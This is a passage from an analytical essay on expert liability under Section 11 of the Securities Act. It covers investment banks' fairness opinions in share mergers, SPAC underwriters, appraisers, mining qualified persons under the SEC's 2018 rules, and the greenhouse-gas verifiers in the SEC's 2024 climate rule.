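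Only people who acquire the new shares can sue under Section 11, and in a merger they are mainly the target's shareholders, who swap their old shares for new ones. The buyer's existing shareholders acquire no new shares, so they have no Section 11 claim over a bank's opinion to the buyer's board that the price was fair to the buyer. The target's shareholders could still sue over that opinion, but they would struggle to show that an opinion about someone else's interests was material to them.

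A larger fee makes consent easier to give. Suppose the buyer issues $2 billion of shares, which then lose 15 percent of their value, or $300 million. If the advising bank made a profit of $15 million on the deal, it would break even at a 5 percent chance of having to pay the whole loss. A firm that only wrote the opinion might make $300,000 and would break even at a 0.1 percent chance. Investors would probably prefer the second firm, because its pay doesn't depend on the merger going through. So Section 11 most discourages the adviser with the least reason to favor the deal. Even so, two such firms, Houlihan Capital and Marshall Stevens, still advertise for the work.

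The comparison with cash mergers is imperfect because a bank can also be liable for an opinion in a proxy statement. Section 14 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers misleading proxy statements. Courts in New York have held that negligence is enough for a claim, while courts elsewhere have sometimes required proof of scienter in claims against outside advisers. Under either standard the shareholder has to prove the bank's fault, whereas under Section 11 the bank has to prove its own diligence. This difference in liability is still smaller than the one auditors face between a registration statement and an ordinary annual report.

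### What the consents say

Banks' consents follow a common form and are rarely longer than a page. The bank typically begins by noting that it wrote its opinion for the board's information and that nobody may quote it elsewhere without permission. It then consents to the inclusion of the opinion in the registration statement and to the references to it under certain headings.

Many banks also limit their consent to the version of the registration statement that the company is about to file. Under staff answer 233.03, a consent on file normally carries over to later amendments, unless the expert's part of the document has changed or the expert limited its consent to a particular amendment. If a bank includes the limit, the company must ask for a new consent for each amendment, and the bank can refuse if it has since learned something troubling.

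In the last sentence of its consent, the bank typically states that by consenting it does not admit that it is one of the persons whose consent Section 7 requires, or that it is an "expert" as the Act uses the term. This reserves the bank's right to argue later that its consent was not needed. The Act does not list bankers among its experts, and a bank may hope to persuade a court that the catch-all for other professions does not cover a merger adviser. Companies usually support the bank's position by listing their auditors, but not the bank, under the heading "Experts" in the registration statement.

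The reservation is probably worth very little. SEC staff have taken the view that the consent is necessary, and Section 11(a)(4) applies to someone who has agreed to be named as the author of a report or valuation, whatever that person prefers to be called. But the sentence costs the bank nothing, and a bank that left it out might seem to be conceding the point. (The company's directors have the opposite interest, because they have less to prove if the bank is an expert.)

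### Limits inside the opinion

The opinion letter gives the bank more useful protection. In it, the bank normally writes that it has relied on the information the companies gave it without independently checking it. The bank also assumes that management prepared its forecasts reasonably, using the best estimates available. An auditor could never write this, because an auditor's job is to check the information. The bank promises only that the price is fair if what management has told it is right.

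This has not always been enough. According to *Defective fairness opinion results in a $5 Million award*, an arbitration panel of the New York Stock Exchange ordered CS First Boston to pay $5 million over its opinion on a 1992 merger of two healthcare companies, even though the bank had disclosed that it relied on the managements' projections. The article describes an industry in "existential crisis", but bankers kept giving opinions, and the response it reports was a bit more attention to their standard wording.

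*Omnicare* has since made such wording more useful to banks, because a court must read an opinion together with its caveats. If the bank has stated plainly that it did not verify the accounts, investors can't easily claim that they took the opinion to mean it had. But if a claim survives anyway, the bank has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation, and the caveat could then be used as evidence that it relied on management's word.

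In its contract with the bank, the client also usually promises to cover the bank's losses and legal costs from any lawsuit over the deal, unless a court finds gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This indemnity is less reliable in a share merger, because the SEC considers such promises unenforceable in Section 11 cases. Contracts therefore often provide that the client and the bank will share the loss if the indemnity fails, with the bank's share capped at its fee. The cap binds only the client, so investors can still collect more than that from the bank, which must then try to recover the excess from a company that may have no money left.

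### "Solely for the board"

Banks also try to limit who may rely on the opinion. In an opinion on an offer and merger involving a firm called Blackstreet, Armory Securities wrote that the letter was "for the use and benefit of" its client. Other banks have stated that no shareholder may rely on the opinion, even as the company used it to persuade shareholders that the price was fair.

SEC staff thought this inconsistent. The SEC's *Excerpt from Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (2000) lists examples such as "This opinion is provided solely/only to the Board of Directors" and tells companies to delete them. A company that wants to keep the language must explain why the bank believes shareholders can't rely on the opinion, and whether the bank would use the disclaimer as a defence against state-law claims. It must also say whether state law has settled that this defence is available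 and, if not, that a court would have to decide. Finally, it must make clear that the availability of the defence won't affect anyone's rights or responsibilities under the federal securities laws.

The disclaimer gives banks little protection under Section 11, since most plaintiffs don't have to prove reliance. Banks were mainly worried about state law. A New York appeals court had held in *Schneider v. Lazard Frères* (1990) that shareholders of RJR Nabisco, the food and tobacco company, could sue the banks that had advised a committee of its directors. Other courts have ruled more favorably for banks. Jenkins (2008), in *Joyce v. Morgan Stanley*, describes a decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that a board's adviser owed the shareholders no fiduciary duty in that case, even though they had received its fairness opinion. He adds that investment banks' lawyers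 spend a lot of time worrying about claims from people who have no contract with the banks.

Yet banks gave way on the wording when SEC staff objected. *SEC Staff Seeking Disclosure As* (2005), a post on a blog for merger lawyers, reports that most companies and their advisers deleted the disputed language. A few SEC examiners had also begun asking companies to state whether shareholders could rely on the opinion. The post advised lawyers to resist, because the examiners were going beyond the official position. If the disclaimer had been essential to the banks, more of them would probably have supplied the explanation or refused consent, but they evidently preferred to delete it and keep the deal moving.

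### Lawsuits over fairness opinions

A fairness opinion is hard to prove false, even when another bank disagrees with it. In *Rubke v. Capitol Bancorp Ltd* (Ninth Circuit, 2009), the holding company Capitol controlled 51 percent of Napa Community Bank in California and offered its own shares for the rest. The offer was worth about $15.90 a share, or 150 percent of book value, and JMP Financial and Howe Barnes gave opinions that it was fair. A committee of minority shareholders hired two other firms, which put the fair value at about $21 a share. Shareholders who had accepted the offer sued Capitol and its chief executive, but not the firms that wrote the opinions.

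The court upheld the dismissal of the Section 11 claim. Because the fairness opinions were statements of opinion, the shareholders had to allege facts showing that the opinions were wrong and that the people behind them knew it. Nothing in the complaint suggested that JMP, Howe Barnes or Capitol had thought the price unfair. The shareholders pointed out that JMP had approved a price of about 150 percent of book value in 26 of 30 earlier transactions, but the court said this did not show that Capitol believed those valuations were incorrect.

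That test is now too strict, because investors can also sue over facts that an opinion leaves out, as the law firm Bernstein Litowitz, which represents investors, points out in *Supreme Court's Omnicare Ruling Advances Investor Rights by Clarifying Liability* (2015). JMP's record might be such a fact. A reasonable shareholder would expect the bank to have valued this particular company, and 26 approvals of about the same figure raise some doubt about whether it did. An innocent explanation is that Capitol usually offered about 150 percent of book value when it bought out local investors. A court today might let the claim go further than the Ninth Circuit did, but the case would still be hard for the shareholders to win.

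Claims against the banks have occasionally survived the early stages of litigation. Global Crossing, which built fibre-optic networks, used its own shares to buy Frontier Corporation in 1999 and two related companies, IXnet and IPC, in 2000. It went bankrupt in early 2002. Investors alleged that it had inflated its revenue, partly by immediately booking all the income from 25-year leases of network capacity. Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley had given fairness opinions on the Frontier merger, and Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ) had given one on the IXnet and IPC merger. All three had consented to the use of their opinions in registration statements. The investors argued that the banks had been at least negligent in failing to discover that the revenue was illusory.

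The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *In re Global Crossing, Ltd. Securities Litigation* (2003), dismissed the claims over the Frontier opinions because the investors had sued too late. It let the Section 11 claim against DLJ go ahead, which meant only that the investors had alleged enough to try to prove it. A group of defendants that included investment banks later agreed to a $99 million settlement. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Global Crossing Settlement Treasury Grows by $99M*, the investors' lawyers linked the claims against the banks to the banks' work as underwriters, so probably none of the money was paid to settle claims over a fairness opinion.

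Bear Stearns did pay something after the drug distributor McKesson merged with HBO & Company (HBOC), a healthcare software company, in January 1999. HBOC's shareholders received 0.37 of a new share for each old one. Three months later, McKesson HBOC announced that it had found improperly recorded sales, and it lost about $9 billion of its market value within a day. The audit eventually uncovered more than $327 million of improper transactions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *In Re McKesson HBOC, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2000). Investors sued almost everyone involved, including Bear Stearns, which had failed to spot the fraud. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, the court later largely upheld the claims against a group of defendants that included the bank.

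The settlements came to more than $1.05 billion. BLB&G's *In re McKesson HBOC, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a summary by the investors' lawyers, lists $960 million from McKesson, $82 million from the auditor Arthur Andersen and $10 million from Bear Stearns. The bank paid less than 1 percent of the total, although $10 million may have been a large part of its fee. The investors had also sued under the proxy and fraud provisions, so the bank's payment can't be attributed to Section 11 alone.

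In 2015 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a judgment of about $76 million against RBC Capital Markets, which had advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its cash merger with a private equity firm's affiliate and given a fairness opinion. RBC had not told the board everything about its efforts to win the job of financing the buyer. The court held RBC liable under state law, not Section 11, for knowingly helping the directors breach their duties.

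### Whether banks treat share mergers differently

If Section 11 frightened banks, they should refuse more often, charge more or hedge their opinions more in share mergers than in cash ones. No published study seems to make this comparison. A difference in fees would also be hard to interpret, because a share merger gives the bank the extra work of valuing the buyer's shares as well as the target.

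SEC staff found the disputed disclaimers in both proxy statements and registration statements, so banks were hedging whether or not Section 11 applied. This fits with Rural/Metro and the worry about state law, and is weak evidence that banks would write cautious letters even if Congress repealed Section 11. The only clear difference in registration statements is the bank's consent, in which it declines to admit that it is an expert.

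Outright refusals would be hard to observe, because a bank could decline to give an opinion before the companies announced the merger, and the board would hire another. But companies routinely pay for mergers in shares and include banks' opinions in their registration statements, so refusals can't be common enough to stop these deals. Banks most likely consent because they earn contingent fees and because an honest opinion on a wide range of values can rarely be proved wrong.

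### Blank-cheque companies and the banks that left

In 2022 some large banks withdrew from mergers, citing a proposed change in liability. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), or blank-cheque company, sells shares to the public before it has any business, then looks for a private company to merge with. Investors who dislike the merger can take their money back. The private company ends up listed on an exchange without an IPO of its own, and so without underwriters who are liable for its registration statement. The banks that had underwritten the SPAC's IPO often helped with the merger. They typically earned 2 percent of the money raised at the IPO and another 3.5 percent only if a merger closed.

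On 30 March 2022 the SEC proposed that a bank that had underwritten a SPAC's IPO and then helped with its merger should also count as an underwriter of the merger. An underwriter's liability is much heavier than the liability for a fairness opinion, because an underwriter also answers for the rest of the registration statement, including a young company's optimistic forecasts. The SEC also proposed requiring a SPAC to state whether it reasonably believed the merger was fair to its outside shareholders. The proposal did not require a fairness opinion, and most SPAC boards had not obtained one in the past, but many lawyers expected boards to want one before making such a statement.

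In May 2022 Bloomberg reported that, because of the proposal, Goldman Sachs was ending its work with most of the SPACs it had taken public and pausing new ones. Citigroup and Bank of America reportedly cut back as well. Some banks resigned from mergers and gave up their deferred fees. Several formally notified the SEC that they had ceased to act, using the withdrawal provision in Section 11(b) that Spencer Gordon had explained to accountants in 1933.

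The market was collapsing at the same time, and that accounts for most of the fall in new SPACs. About 610 went public in the United States in 2021 and 86 in 2022. The decline began before the SEC published its proposal. Fewer than 60 SPACs went public in the first quarter of 2022, almost all of them before the proposal, compared with nearly 300 in the same quarter a year earlier. Ordinary IPOs, for which the SEC was not changing liability, fell nearly as steeply, from roughly 400 in 2021 to about 70 in 2022. Interest rates were rising, and the shares of many companies that had merged with SPACs had already done badly.

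The resignations are harder to attribute to the market. A bank with fewer SPACs to sell would do less of the business, but it would not normally turn down fees for work it had already done. Fear of liability is a better explanation, and so is fear of association with a merger that looked likely to end in lawsuits. Some of the fees may have been worth little by then, because many of these mergers were never going to close. Still, the resignations are among the better evidence that banks will forgo income to avoid Section 11 liability, even when a rule has only been proposed.

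The SEC adopted its final rules on 24 January 2024 and dropped its proposal to treat banks automatically as underwriters. It warned that a bank might still be an underwriter in a SPAC merger, depending on what the bank did. The private company must now sign the registration statement alongside the SPAC, which makes the company and its directors liable under Section 11. The SEC also dropped the proposed requirement for a statement about fairness. A SPAC must describe its board's conclusions about the merger only if the law of its home jurisdiction requires the board to reach them. If the SPAC has obtained an outside opinion that bears materially on the decision, it must disclose and file the opinion.

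New SPACs recovered to more than 100 in 2025, and Goldman Sachs reportedly returned to underwriting them that year. By then the SEC had softened the rule and investors were buying again, so neither the banks' departure nor their return shows whether they were responding to the rule or to investor demand. Meanwhile, SPAC boards had begun to buy fairness opinions more often, many of them from small specialist firms. Those firms charged much smaller fees and took on a narrower liability than the one the large banks had avoided by leaving, and investors with a large loss could collect much less from them.

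## Appraisers and mining engineers: unnamed when they may be, named when they must be

A board that pays for a fairness opinion usually wants shareholders to know about it, but a company that hires an appraiser often wants only the valuation. SEC staff let the company publish the valuation as its own without naming the appraiser, who then has no liability under Section 11. Mining companies can't do this with their mineral estimates. Since 2021 they have had to support those estimates with a report from a qualified engineer or geologist, and to file that expert's consent whenever the report goes into a registration statement. Mining engineers, unlike appraisers, therefore usually have to accept the liability to get the work.

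### Whose figure it is

When one company buys another, accounting rules require the buyer to divide the price among the things it bought, such as buildings, patents and customer relationships. Few finance departments know how to value a patent, so companies hire appraisers. The appraised values go into the notes to the accounts, and from there into a registration statement the next time the company sells securities.

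In November 2008 SEC staff explained when such an appraiser must consent, in answer 141.02 on the Securities Act and again in answer 233.02 on the rules under it. PwC reprints both answers, and the SEC (2025) still lists the explanation among its staff's interpretations. A company does not have to mention an appraiser simply because it relied on one. It needs consent only if it includes or summarizes the appraiser's opinion and attributes it to the appraiser. If it mentions an appraiser, it must make clear whether the figure is the appraiser's or its own.

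The staff used the division of a purchase price as their example. With an invented company and appraiser, the two versions might read like this:

| Wording in the registration statement | Does the appraiser have to consent? | Can buyers sue the appraiser under Section 11? |
|---|---|---|
| "The value of the acquired patents, $40 million, comes from a report by Hale Appraisal." | Yes | Yes |
| "Management valued the acquired patents at $40 million. In doing so it relied in part on an outside appraiser's report." | No | No |

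The report and the $40 million are the same in both versions. An appraiser who dislikes the risk can ask for the second wording before taking the job, and the company has little reason to object. Directors and underwriters gain little from the appraiser's name because these figures appear in audited accounts, and they can already rely on the auditor for them.

The second wording isn't always available. The staff warned that other disclosure rules may require a company to include or summarize an outside report, particularly in some mergers, or to add any other information needed to keep the document from being misleading. A company that must quote an appraiser who won't consent can apply for a hardship waiver under the SEC's Rule 437 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Application to dispense with consent*). It must file the application and a supporting affidavit before the registration statement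 takes effect. A company that could solve the problem by rewriting one sentence would probably struggle to show hardship.

### Property funds that name their appraisers

Some companies name their appraisers although no rule requires it. The best examples are non-traded real estate investment trusts (REITs), whose shares aren't listed on an exchange. A REIT owns income-producing property and pays most of its income to shareholders. The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2013) describes the typical non-traded REIT as one that sells shares to ordinary investors over several years and has an outside manager, often an affiliate. Its shareholders can't look up a market price, so they depend on the value the REIT publishes.

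That value matters most in funds that sell and buy back their shares at net asset value (NAV), which is roughly

NAV per share = (value of the properties and other assets − debts) ÷ number of shares.

Suppose a fund has $2 billion of property, $1 billion of debt and 100 million shares, so each share is worth $10. If the appraiser has overvalued the property and it is worth only $1.9 billion, each share is worth $9. A 5 percent fall in the value of the property lowers the value of the shares by 10 percent because the debt stays the same. People who buy at $10 overpay, and people who sell back to the fund at $10 gain at the expense of those who stay. In a 2022 letter to the SEC, a Nuveen fund acknowledged that when its published value is out of date, either departing or new shareholders may benefit, depending on the direction of the error.

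Brokers used to list shares of non-traded REITs on customers' account statements at the original offering price, often for years, even as fees and falling property values reduced what the shares were worth. FINRA changed this with rules that took effect in April 2016. Once a non-traded REIT has been selling shares for a couple of years, brokers may take part in its public offering only if it publishes a value based on valuations done at least once a year by an outside expert, or with the expert's "material assistance or confirmation."

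FINRA originally proposed that funds also name the expert, but it dropped that requirement before the SEC (2014) approved the rules, and both bodies rejected a commenter's request to restore it. DLA Piper's *NAV REIT valuations* (2023) recounts this history and surveys the ten NAV funds that had raised the most money over the previous year. Nine named an independent valuation adviser anyway. The tenth named nobody and said it might use several.

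DLA Piper says a fund might want to name its appraiser because doing so gives brokers and investors more confidence in the valuation and lightens the burden on the fund's directors and underwriters under Section 11. The second reason is stronger here than for acquired patents. American accounts normally show a REIT's buildings at their historical cost less depreciation, so the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the current values that go into the share price. If no appraiser takes responsibility for those values, directors and underwriters have to investigate them.

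The appraisers have a commercial reason to go along with this. Five of the ten funds have an adviser that appraises every property every month, which is steady work. Suppose the fund in the example sells 20 million shares at $10 when they are worth $9, so that buyers overpay by $20 million. An appraiser that makes $500,000 a year from the fund would break even at a 2.5 percent chance of having to pay that sum. (These are invented figures, and a fund that keeps selling shares adds to the appraiser's exposure every year as well as to its fees.)

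The survey counts names rather than consents, so it doesn't establish that all nine advisers accepted Section 11 liability. A fund can say that an adviser helped but that the final values are its own. The adviser's work also usually doesn't extend to the share price. Only one of the ten funds has a valuation expert review its monthly NAV calculation. One fund records all its debts at cost, and two others don't adjust mortgages and credit lines that they intend to hold to maturity. Investors could therefore pay the wrong price even if an appraiser valued every building correctly.

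### What investors lose with the name

When a company leaves out the appraiser's name, buyers can't sue the appraiser under Section 11, but they can still sue the other defendants. If no auditor vouches for the figure either, directors and underwriters, who have money to lose, must prove that they investigated it. Leaving out the name may therefore lead them to check the figure more.

But under *Hunt*, the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Bloom Energy case, a company's own figure can count as an opinion if reaching it took judgment, as a valuation clearly does. A management that honestly passes on a careless appraiser's number might therefore owe buyers nothing in the western states, unless it left out something important about how it got the number. The appraiser would owe them nothing under Section 11 either.

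Investors also can't look up the record of an appraiser they can't identify, so they couldn't tell if the same firm had overvalued three other funds. They can also lose information about the appraiser's motives, because Item 509, a disclosure rule reproduced by FindLaw, covers only an expert "named in the registration statement." The rule requires disclosure of whether such an expert has a substantial interest in the company or worked for a contingent fee.

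SEC staff try to make up for some of this in non-traded REITs. Under their 2013 guidance, they ask a fund to explain who did what in the valuation, any conflicts involving outside advisers, and any material difference between the published value and an adviser's recommendation. An investor might then learn that the adviser recommended $9.60 and the board chose $10, which is probably more useful than the adviser's name. The guidance isn't binding, though, and it was written for these funds rather than for companies in general. Morrison Foerster's *An Analysis of 2021 and 2022 SEC Comments Issued to REITs* includes a similar staff comment, which asked a fund that had published its property values whether it had considered disclosing the methods and significant assumptions behind them.

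### Mining companies need a qualified person

Before the current rules, the SEC didn't require mining companies to use an expert. In its guidance, it asked companies to name whoever had estimated their reserves and disclose that person's relationship to the company, but it set no standards for experience or training. It also kept most companies from publishing mineral resource estimates. A resource is a deposit with reasonable prospects of profitable extraction, and a reserve is the part that a more detailed study has shown to be worth mining. Resource estimates are less certain, but resources may account for most of the value of a young company that hasn't opened a mine.

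The SEC's *Modernization of Property Disclosures for Mining Registrants* (2018) changed both policies for financial years beginning in 2021 or later. A company with material mining operations must now disclose resources as well as reserves and base both on the work of a "qualified person," a mining professional who belongs to a recognized professional organization and has at least five years of relevant experience. For each important property, the qualified person signs a summary of the technical findings. The company files the summary when it first discloses a resource or reserve, and again when the estimate changes materially.

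The qualified person also has to consent in writing. If the company is filing a registration statement, or later incorporates its annual report into one, it must file that consent with the SEC, and the qualified person becomes an expert under Section 11. A mining company can't avoid this by writing that management estimated the gold after considering an engineer's report, because it has to file the report. If its engineer refuses to consent, the company can look for another one or publish no estimate. Even a company that is already mining can legally omit the estimate, but the SEC would then classify it as an exploration-stage company, which would probably make it less attractive to investors.

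### What commenters predicted

The SEC received more than 60 letters about its 2016 proposal. Thirteen commenters opposed Section 11 liability for qualified persons. Some argued that the company's board is responsible for its public reports, and that professional bodies already discipline incompetent members. Eight commenters warned that liability would make professionals less willing to act as qualified persons, which would raise the cost of hiring them and could discourage companies from hiring them at all.

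Most of those eight would have been hiring qualified persons or advising the companies that did. They included law firms, mining companies such as Freeport-McMoRan, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The main exception was the Mining and Metallurgical Society of America, a professional association. None of the four mining consultancies that the SEC lists among its commenters was in this group, although they employ many of the people who would face the liability. One of them, SRK Consulting, called the consent requirement very important because it lets an engineer check how the company has described the work. Consultancies stood to gain from a rule that obliged companies to hire qualified people, so their silence on shortages isn't conclusive, but the warning would have been more persuasive coming from them.

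More than twice as many commenters, 28 including SRK, made a narrower request. They wanted a qualified person to be able to disclaim responsibility for information from other experts or from the company on legal, political, environmental and tax matters. Whether a gold deposit is worth mining depends on permits, land rights and taxes as well as geology, and few geologists are also experts in tax law. These commenters seem to have worried more about liability for other people's mistakes than for their own estimates.

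### What the SEC conceded

The SEC refused to exempt qualified persons. It pointed out that Section 11 explicitly mentions engineers, and that people named as having prepared reserve estimates were already liable. It did change the rules in two ways to reduce the risk.

A consulting firm may now sign the report and give the consent itself, without naming the employee who did the work. Buyers can then sue the firm but not the employee under Section 11. The SEC described this as shifting liability to an entity "more equipped to bear it." The compromise over audit partners is similar, except that it requires the partner's name to appear in a separate form. An engineer who works for the mining company itself must still consent personally, and so bears a liability that a consulting firm's employee can avoid, despite probably having the least money of anyone involved.

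The other concession covers information from the mining company. Suppose a report concludes that a mine holds 2 million ounces of gold worth extracting, on the assumption that the company will get a water permit. The table shows who would be liable under Section 11 for different mistakes if a consulting firm signed the report and the other conditions for a claim are met.

| Mistake | Is the consulting firm liable? | Is the mining company liable? |
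|---|---|---|
| The firm misread the drilling results | Yes, unless it proves diligence | Yes |
| The mining company was wrong about the permit, and the report properly disclosed the firm's reliance on it | No | Yes |
| The firm hired an environmental specialist, who was wrong about the permit | Yes, unless it proves diligence | Yes |

To get the protection in the second row, the firm must identify, in a separate section of the report, the information it took from the company, and explain why relying on it was reasonable. The protection covers only certain subjects outside the qualified person's expertise, such as legal and environmental matters, marketing plans and economic trends. Investment banks include a similar caveat in fairness opinions, but a court may give it no weight. The mining rule itself states that the information from the company isn't part of what the expert prepared or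 certified.

The SEC would not let the engineer disclaim the work of the specialist in the third row, because that specialist doesn't have to file a consent and neither of them would then be accountable for the work. The engineer can at least choose the specialist and negotiate the terms. This is sensible, but it probably gives engineers a reason to prefer that the mining company hire the specialist and pass on the findings.

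The Chamber of Commerce also complained that the SEC hadn't explained how a qualified person could prove diligence. The SEC declined to explain, saying that it doesn't usually give such advice.

### What the liability might cost

The SEC expected qualified persons to ask for more money because of Section 11, but had no data on how much. SRK told the SEC that qualified persons already earned 15 to 25 percent more than other mining professionals, a premium that didn't seem to include anything for this liability. The Mining and Metallurgical Society cited increases in companies' liability insurance "well into six figures."

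A large consultancy can spread this cost across its reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that the extra insurance cost $300,000 a year and the firm signed thirty reports. It would need to charge $10,000 more for each. A small exploration company that uses its own chief geologist would have to pay the whole $300,000. Commenters told the SEC that in some small companies the only qualified persons were executives, and that others might have nobody with the right experience.

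Small companies also have less to gain from publishing an estimate. The SEC cites a study of 624 resource announcements by Australian mining companies between 2005 and 2008, in which share prices rose on the day by an average of 2.5 percent more than those of comparable companies. That gain would be $25 million for a company worth $1 billion, which would easily cover the insurance, but only $250,000 for one worth $10 million, which would not be enough. The comparison is crude, because some of the rise reflects good news about the deposit that would have come out eventually.

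The SEC thought a shortage of qualified persons was unlikely for large mining properties, because many Americans already had the credentials, but possible for small companies and unusual minerals. It expected some professionals to take responsibility for only part of a report rather than leave the market, so a company might need to hire several. The rules make this easier by letting each person sign and consent to only their own sections. Some small companies might find compliance too expensive and leave their mineral resources out of SEC filings, which would give their investors less information.

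### Canada's version

Canada already required reports from qualified persons under a rule called National Instrument 43-101, and the SEC based most of its technical report requirements on the Canadian form. Canadian rules let the qualified person disclaim more than the SEC's do. An engineer there can disclaim responsibility for legal, political, environmental and tax matters even if the information came from another expert rather than from the company.

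Canada sometimes requires the qualified person to be independent of the company, for example when a company first reports a resource or when an estimate at least doubles. The SEC never requires independence, only disclosure of whether the person is an employee or has certain other ties to the company. It wanted to limit costs, and noted that an outside consultant who earns most of his income from one company may not be very independent anyway. It also acknowledged some evidence in favor of using outsiders, from Muller and Riedl's 2002 study of British property companies. Traders quoted narrower gaps between buying and selling prices for companies that used outside appraisers than for those that valued their own buildings, which suggests that the traders worried less about what insiders knew.

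The SEC conceded that experience in countries without anything like Section 11 suggests that a qualified-person rule does some good on its own, but argued that liability would "amplify the benefits" by making people more careful. Canada is a poor test of the rule on its own, because experts there can also be liable. Ontario's Securities Act lets people who buy under a prospectus sue an expert over a report that the expert agreed to have included in it. Under an arrangement between the two countries, established Canadian companies can also sell shares in the United States using their Canadian mining reports. They still file a registration statement under the U.S. Securities Act, so an engineer who consents to being named in one can face a claim under Section 11.

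### Testing the predictions

The SEC published its analysis two years before any company had to comply, so its view of the supply of engineers was a forecast, as May's and Landis's views of accountants were in 1933. Some engineers were evidently willing to accept the liability, since companies that relied on an outside mining expert in a registration statement already had to file the expert's consent, and experts were giving it. But a company that couldn't find a willing expert could previously use its own staff or no expert at all, so the consents on file leave out the companies that engineers had turned away.

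Evidence from after 2021 would be a better test, but it would be easy to misread. Fees could rise because more companies were competing for the same engineers, even if none of those engineers cared about Section 11. As with auditors, a lack of lawsuits would be ambiguous and refusals would be hard to count. The strongest evidence might be small companies that publish resource estimates in Canada or Australia but omit them from their American filings, especially if they could afford the report but couldn't find anyone to sign it.

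## Greenhouse-gas verifiers: a regulator exempts a young profession

In 2018 the SEC refused to exempt mining engineers from Section 11, despite warnings that the liability would deter them from giving opinions. In March 2024 it partly accepted the same warning about greenhouse-gas verifiers. It adopted a rule that required larger companies to have an outside firm check some of the emissions they reported, and that specified which of those firms investors could sue as experts. The rule never took effect. Opponents challenged it in court, the SEC suspended it within weeks, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw it. No verifier ever had to decide whether to sign a report under the rule, so it is evidence only of how the SEC expected verifiers to respond to liability.

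### Two strengths of assurance

The rule covered a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own furnaces and trucks (Scope 1), and the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys (Scope 2). Companies had to report these emissions only if they were material. The requirement applied to the biggest companies, which the SEC calls "large accelerated filers", and to the next group, "accelerated filers", except for some that the rule exempted. Tuch (2025), in *Climate Disclosure and the Transformation of Gatekeeping*, puts the two groups at about 34 and 10 percent, respectively, of American companies that report to the SEC.

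Companies rarely measure emissions at the chimney. They usually calculate them, in the simplest case as

emissions = activity × emission factor.

McDermott's *Text of Final Rules* (2024) defines an emission factor as a multiplier that turns data such as kilowatt-hours of electricity into emissions. A company that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours would report 40,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide with a factor of 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 50,000 with a factor of 0.5. A verifier checks the electricity bills, the choice of factor, and whether the company has left out any of its plants.

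A verifier can do this at two levels. For reasonable assurance it does enough work to state that the emissions figures are free of material error, which is as strong as the opinion in a financial audit. For limited assurance it does much less, and states only that it has found nothing to suggest that the figures need a material change. The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required the verifier's consent, with liability to follow. The final rule made liability depend on the level:

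| Assurance over the emissions figures | Does the verifier have to consent? | Can buyers sue the verifier under Section 11? | What must underwriters prove if the figures are false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | No | No | That they reasonably investigated the figures and believed them |
| Reasonable | Yes | Yes, unless it proves diligence | That they had no reasonable ground to disbelieve the figures |

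Investors could still sue any verifier for fraud under Rule 10b-5.

The liability would have arrived slowly. According to the law firm Cooley's summary of the rule (2024), the biggest companies would have had to report emissions from fiscal 2026, get limited assurance from fiscal 2029, and get reasonable assurance only from fiscal 2033. The next group would have needed limited assurance from fiscal 2031 and never reasonable assurance. So for the first four years of compulsory checking, no verifier would have faced Section 11 liability over a report that the rule required. Tuch's table lists the biggest companies' verifiers as liable experts, which would have been true only from fiscal 2033.

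A company could also buy assurance that the rule didn't require. It then had to name the verifier and describe the work, but that description didn't make the verifier an expert. If the company filed a reasonable-assurance report as well, the verifier might have to consent and accept liability as an expert.

The SEC's terms required every verifier, at either level, to be an "expert in GHG emissions" with significant experience. It was slightly odd, then, that the law would have treated verifiers at the limited level as non-experts.

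### The exemption for quarterly reviews

The exemption follows the pattern of an older one for accountants. Listed companies publish unaudited quarterly accounts, which an auditor may review, mostly by questioning management and looking for figures that seem out of line, without counting stock or writing to debtors. Such a review also gives limited assurance. Under Rule 436(c), the report on it doesn't count as part of a registration statement that an accountant has prepared or certified, so the auditor has no Section 11 liability for it. Instead of a consent, the auditor supplies a letter acknowledging that the company is using the report. The climate rule used the same exclusion and the same kind of letter, in which the verifier "acknowledges its awareness" that its report appears in a registration statement.

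When an accountant's work short of an audit is exempt from expert liability, underwriters carry more of the risk, as the WorldCom litigation showed. WorldCom's registration statements relied on unaudited figures for the first quarters of 2000 and 2001. Arthur Andersen had given the underwriters comfort letters, in which an auditor offers some assurance about figures outside the audited accounts. The underwriters argued that they could rely on these letters unless something had put them on notice of a problem. The court disagreed, as Tuch recounts, and held that a comfort letter was important evidence of a reasonable investigation but not enough by itself. It did not require underwriters to hire their own accountants in every case, but said a prudent underwriter might do so if it came across aggressive accounting on a significant issue.

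The SEC expected its climate rule to have a similar effect. Cooley reports that the agency thought underwriters would face extra due diligence costs where the verifier was not an expert.

### Why the SEC expected verifiers to refuse

The SEC agreed with commenters that the risk of Section 11 claims "could deter or reduce the number of attestation providers" (its term for verifiers) prepared to sign reports. It said it was limiting the exemption to limited assurance to encourage verifiers to take on that work. The SEC relied on the commenters' opinion and cited no figures on fees, insurance or refusals. Better evidence would have been hard to find, since hardly any verifiers can have had experience of Section 11.

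Commenters who supported assurance said it would make the emissions figures more accurate. Opponents said that it would cost more than it was worth, that the figures involved too much judgment, or that the SEC should use the Environmental Protection Agency's existing verification process. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told the SEC that checking emissions accurately enough to be useful to investors would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible". Some investors wanted companies to move from limited to reasonable assurance, and CAQ's *SEC Climate Rule Part 2* (2024) predicted that these investors would be disappointed that the smaller companies never had to.

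Mining engineers got no such exemption, but the two professions differ in ways that may justify the unequal treatment. Some engineers were already consenting when the SEC wrote the mining rule. Their profession also has reasonably settled standards, whereas the climate rule let verifiers choose among several sets, from accounting bodies and the International Organization for Standardization.

That choice matters for the due diligence defence. The court in *BarChris* wrote that accountants should not be held to a higher standard than their own profession recognizes. An auditor who follows recognized standards therefore has a good idea of what will satisfy a judge. A verifier has no generally accepted standard to follow, so it would consent without knowing how much checking was enough.

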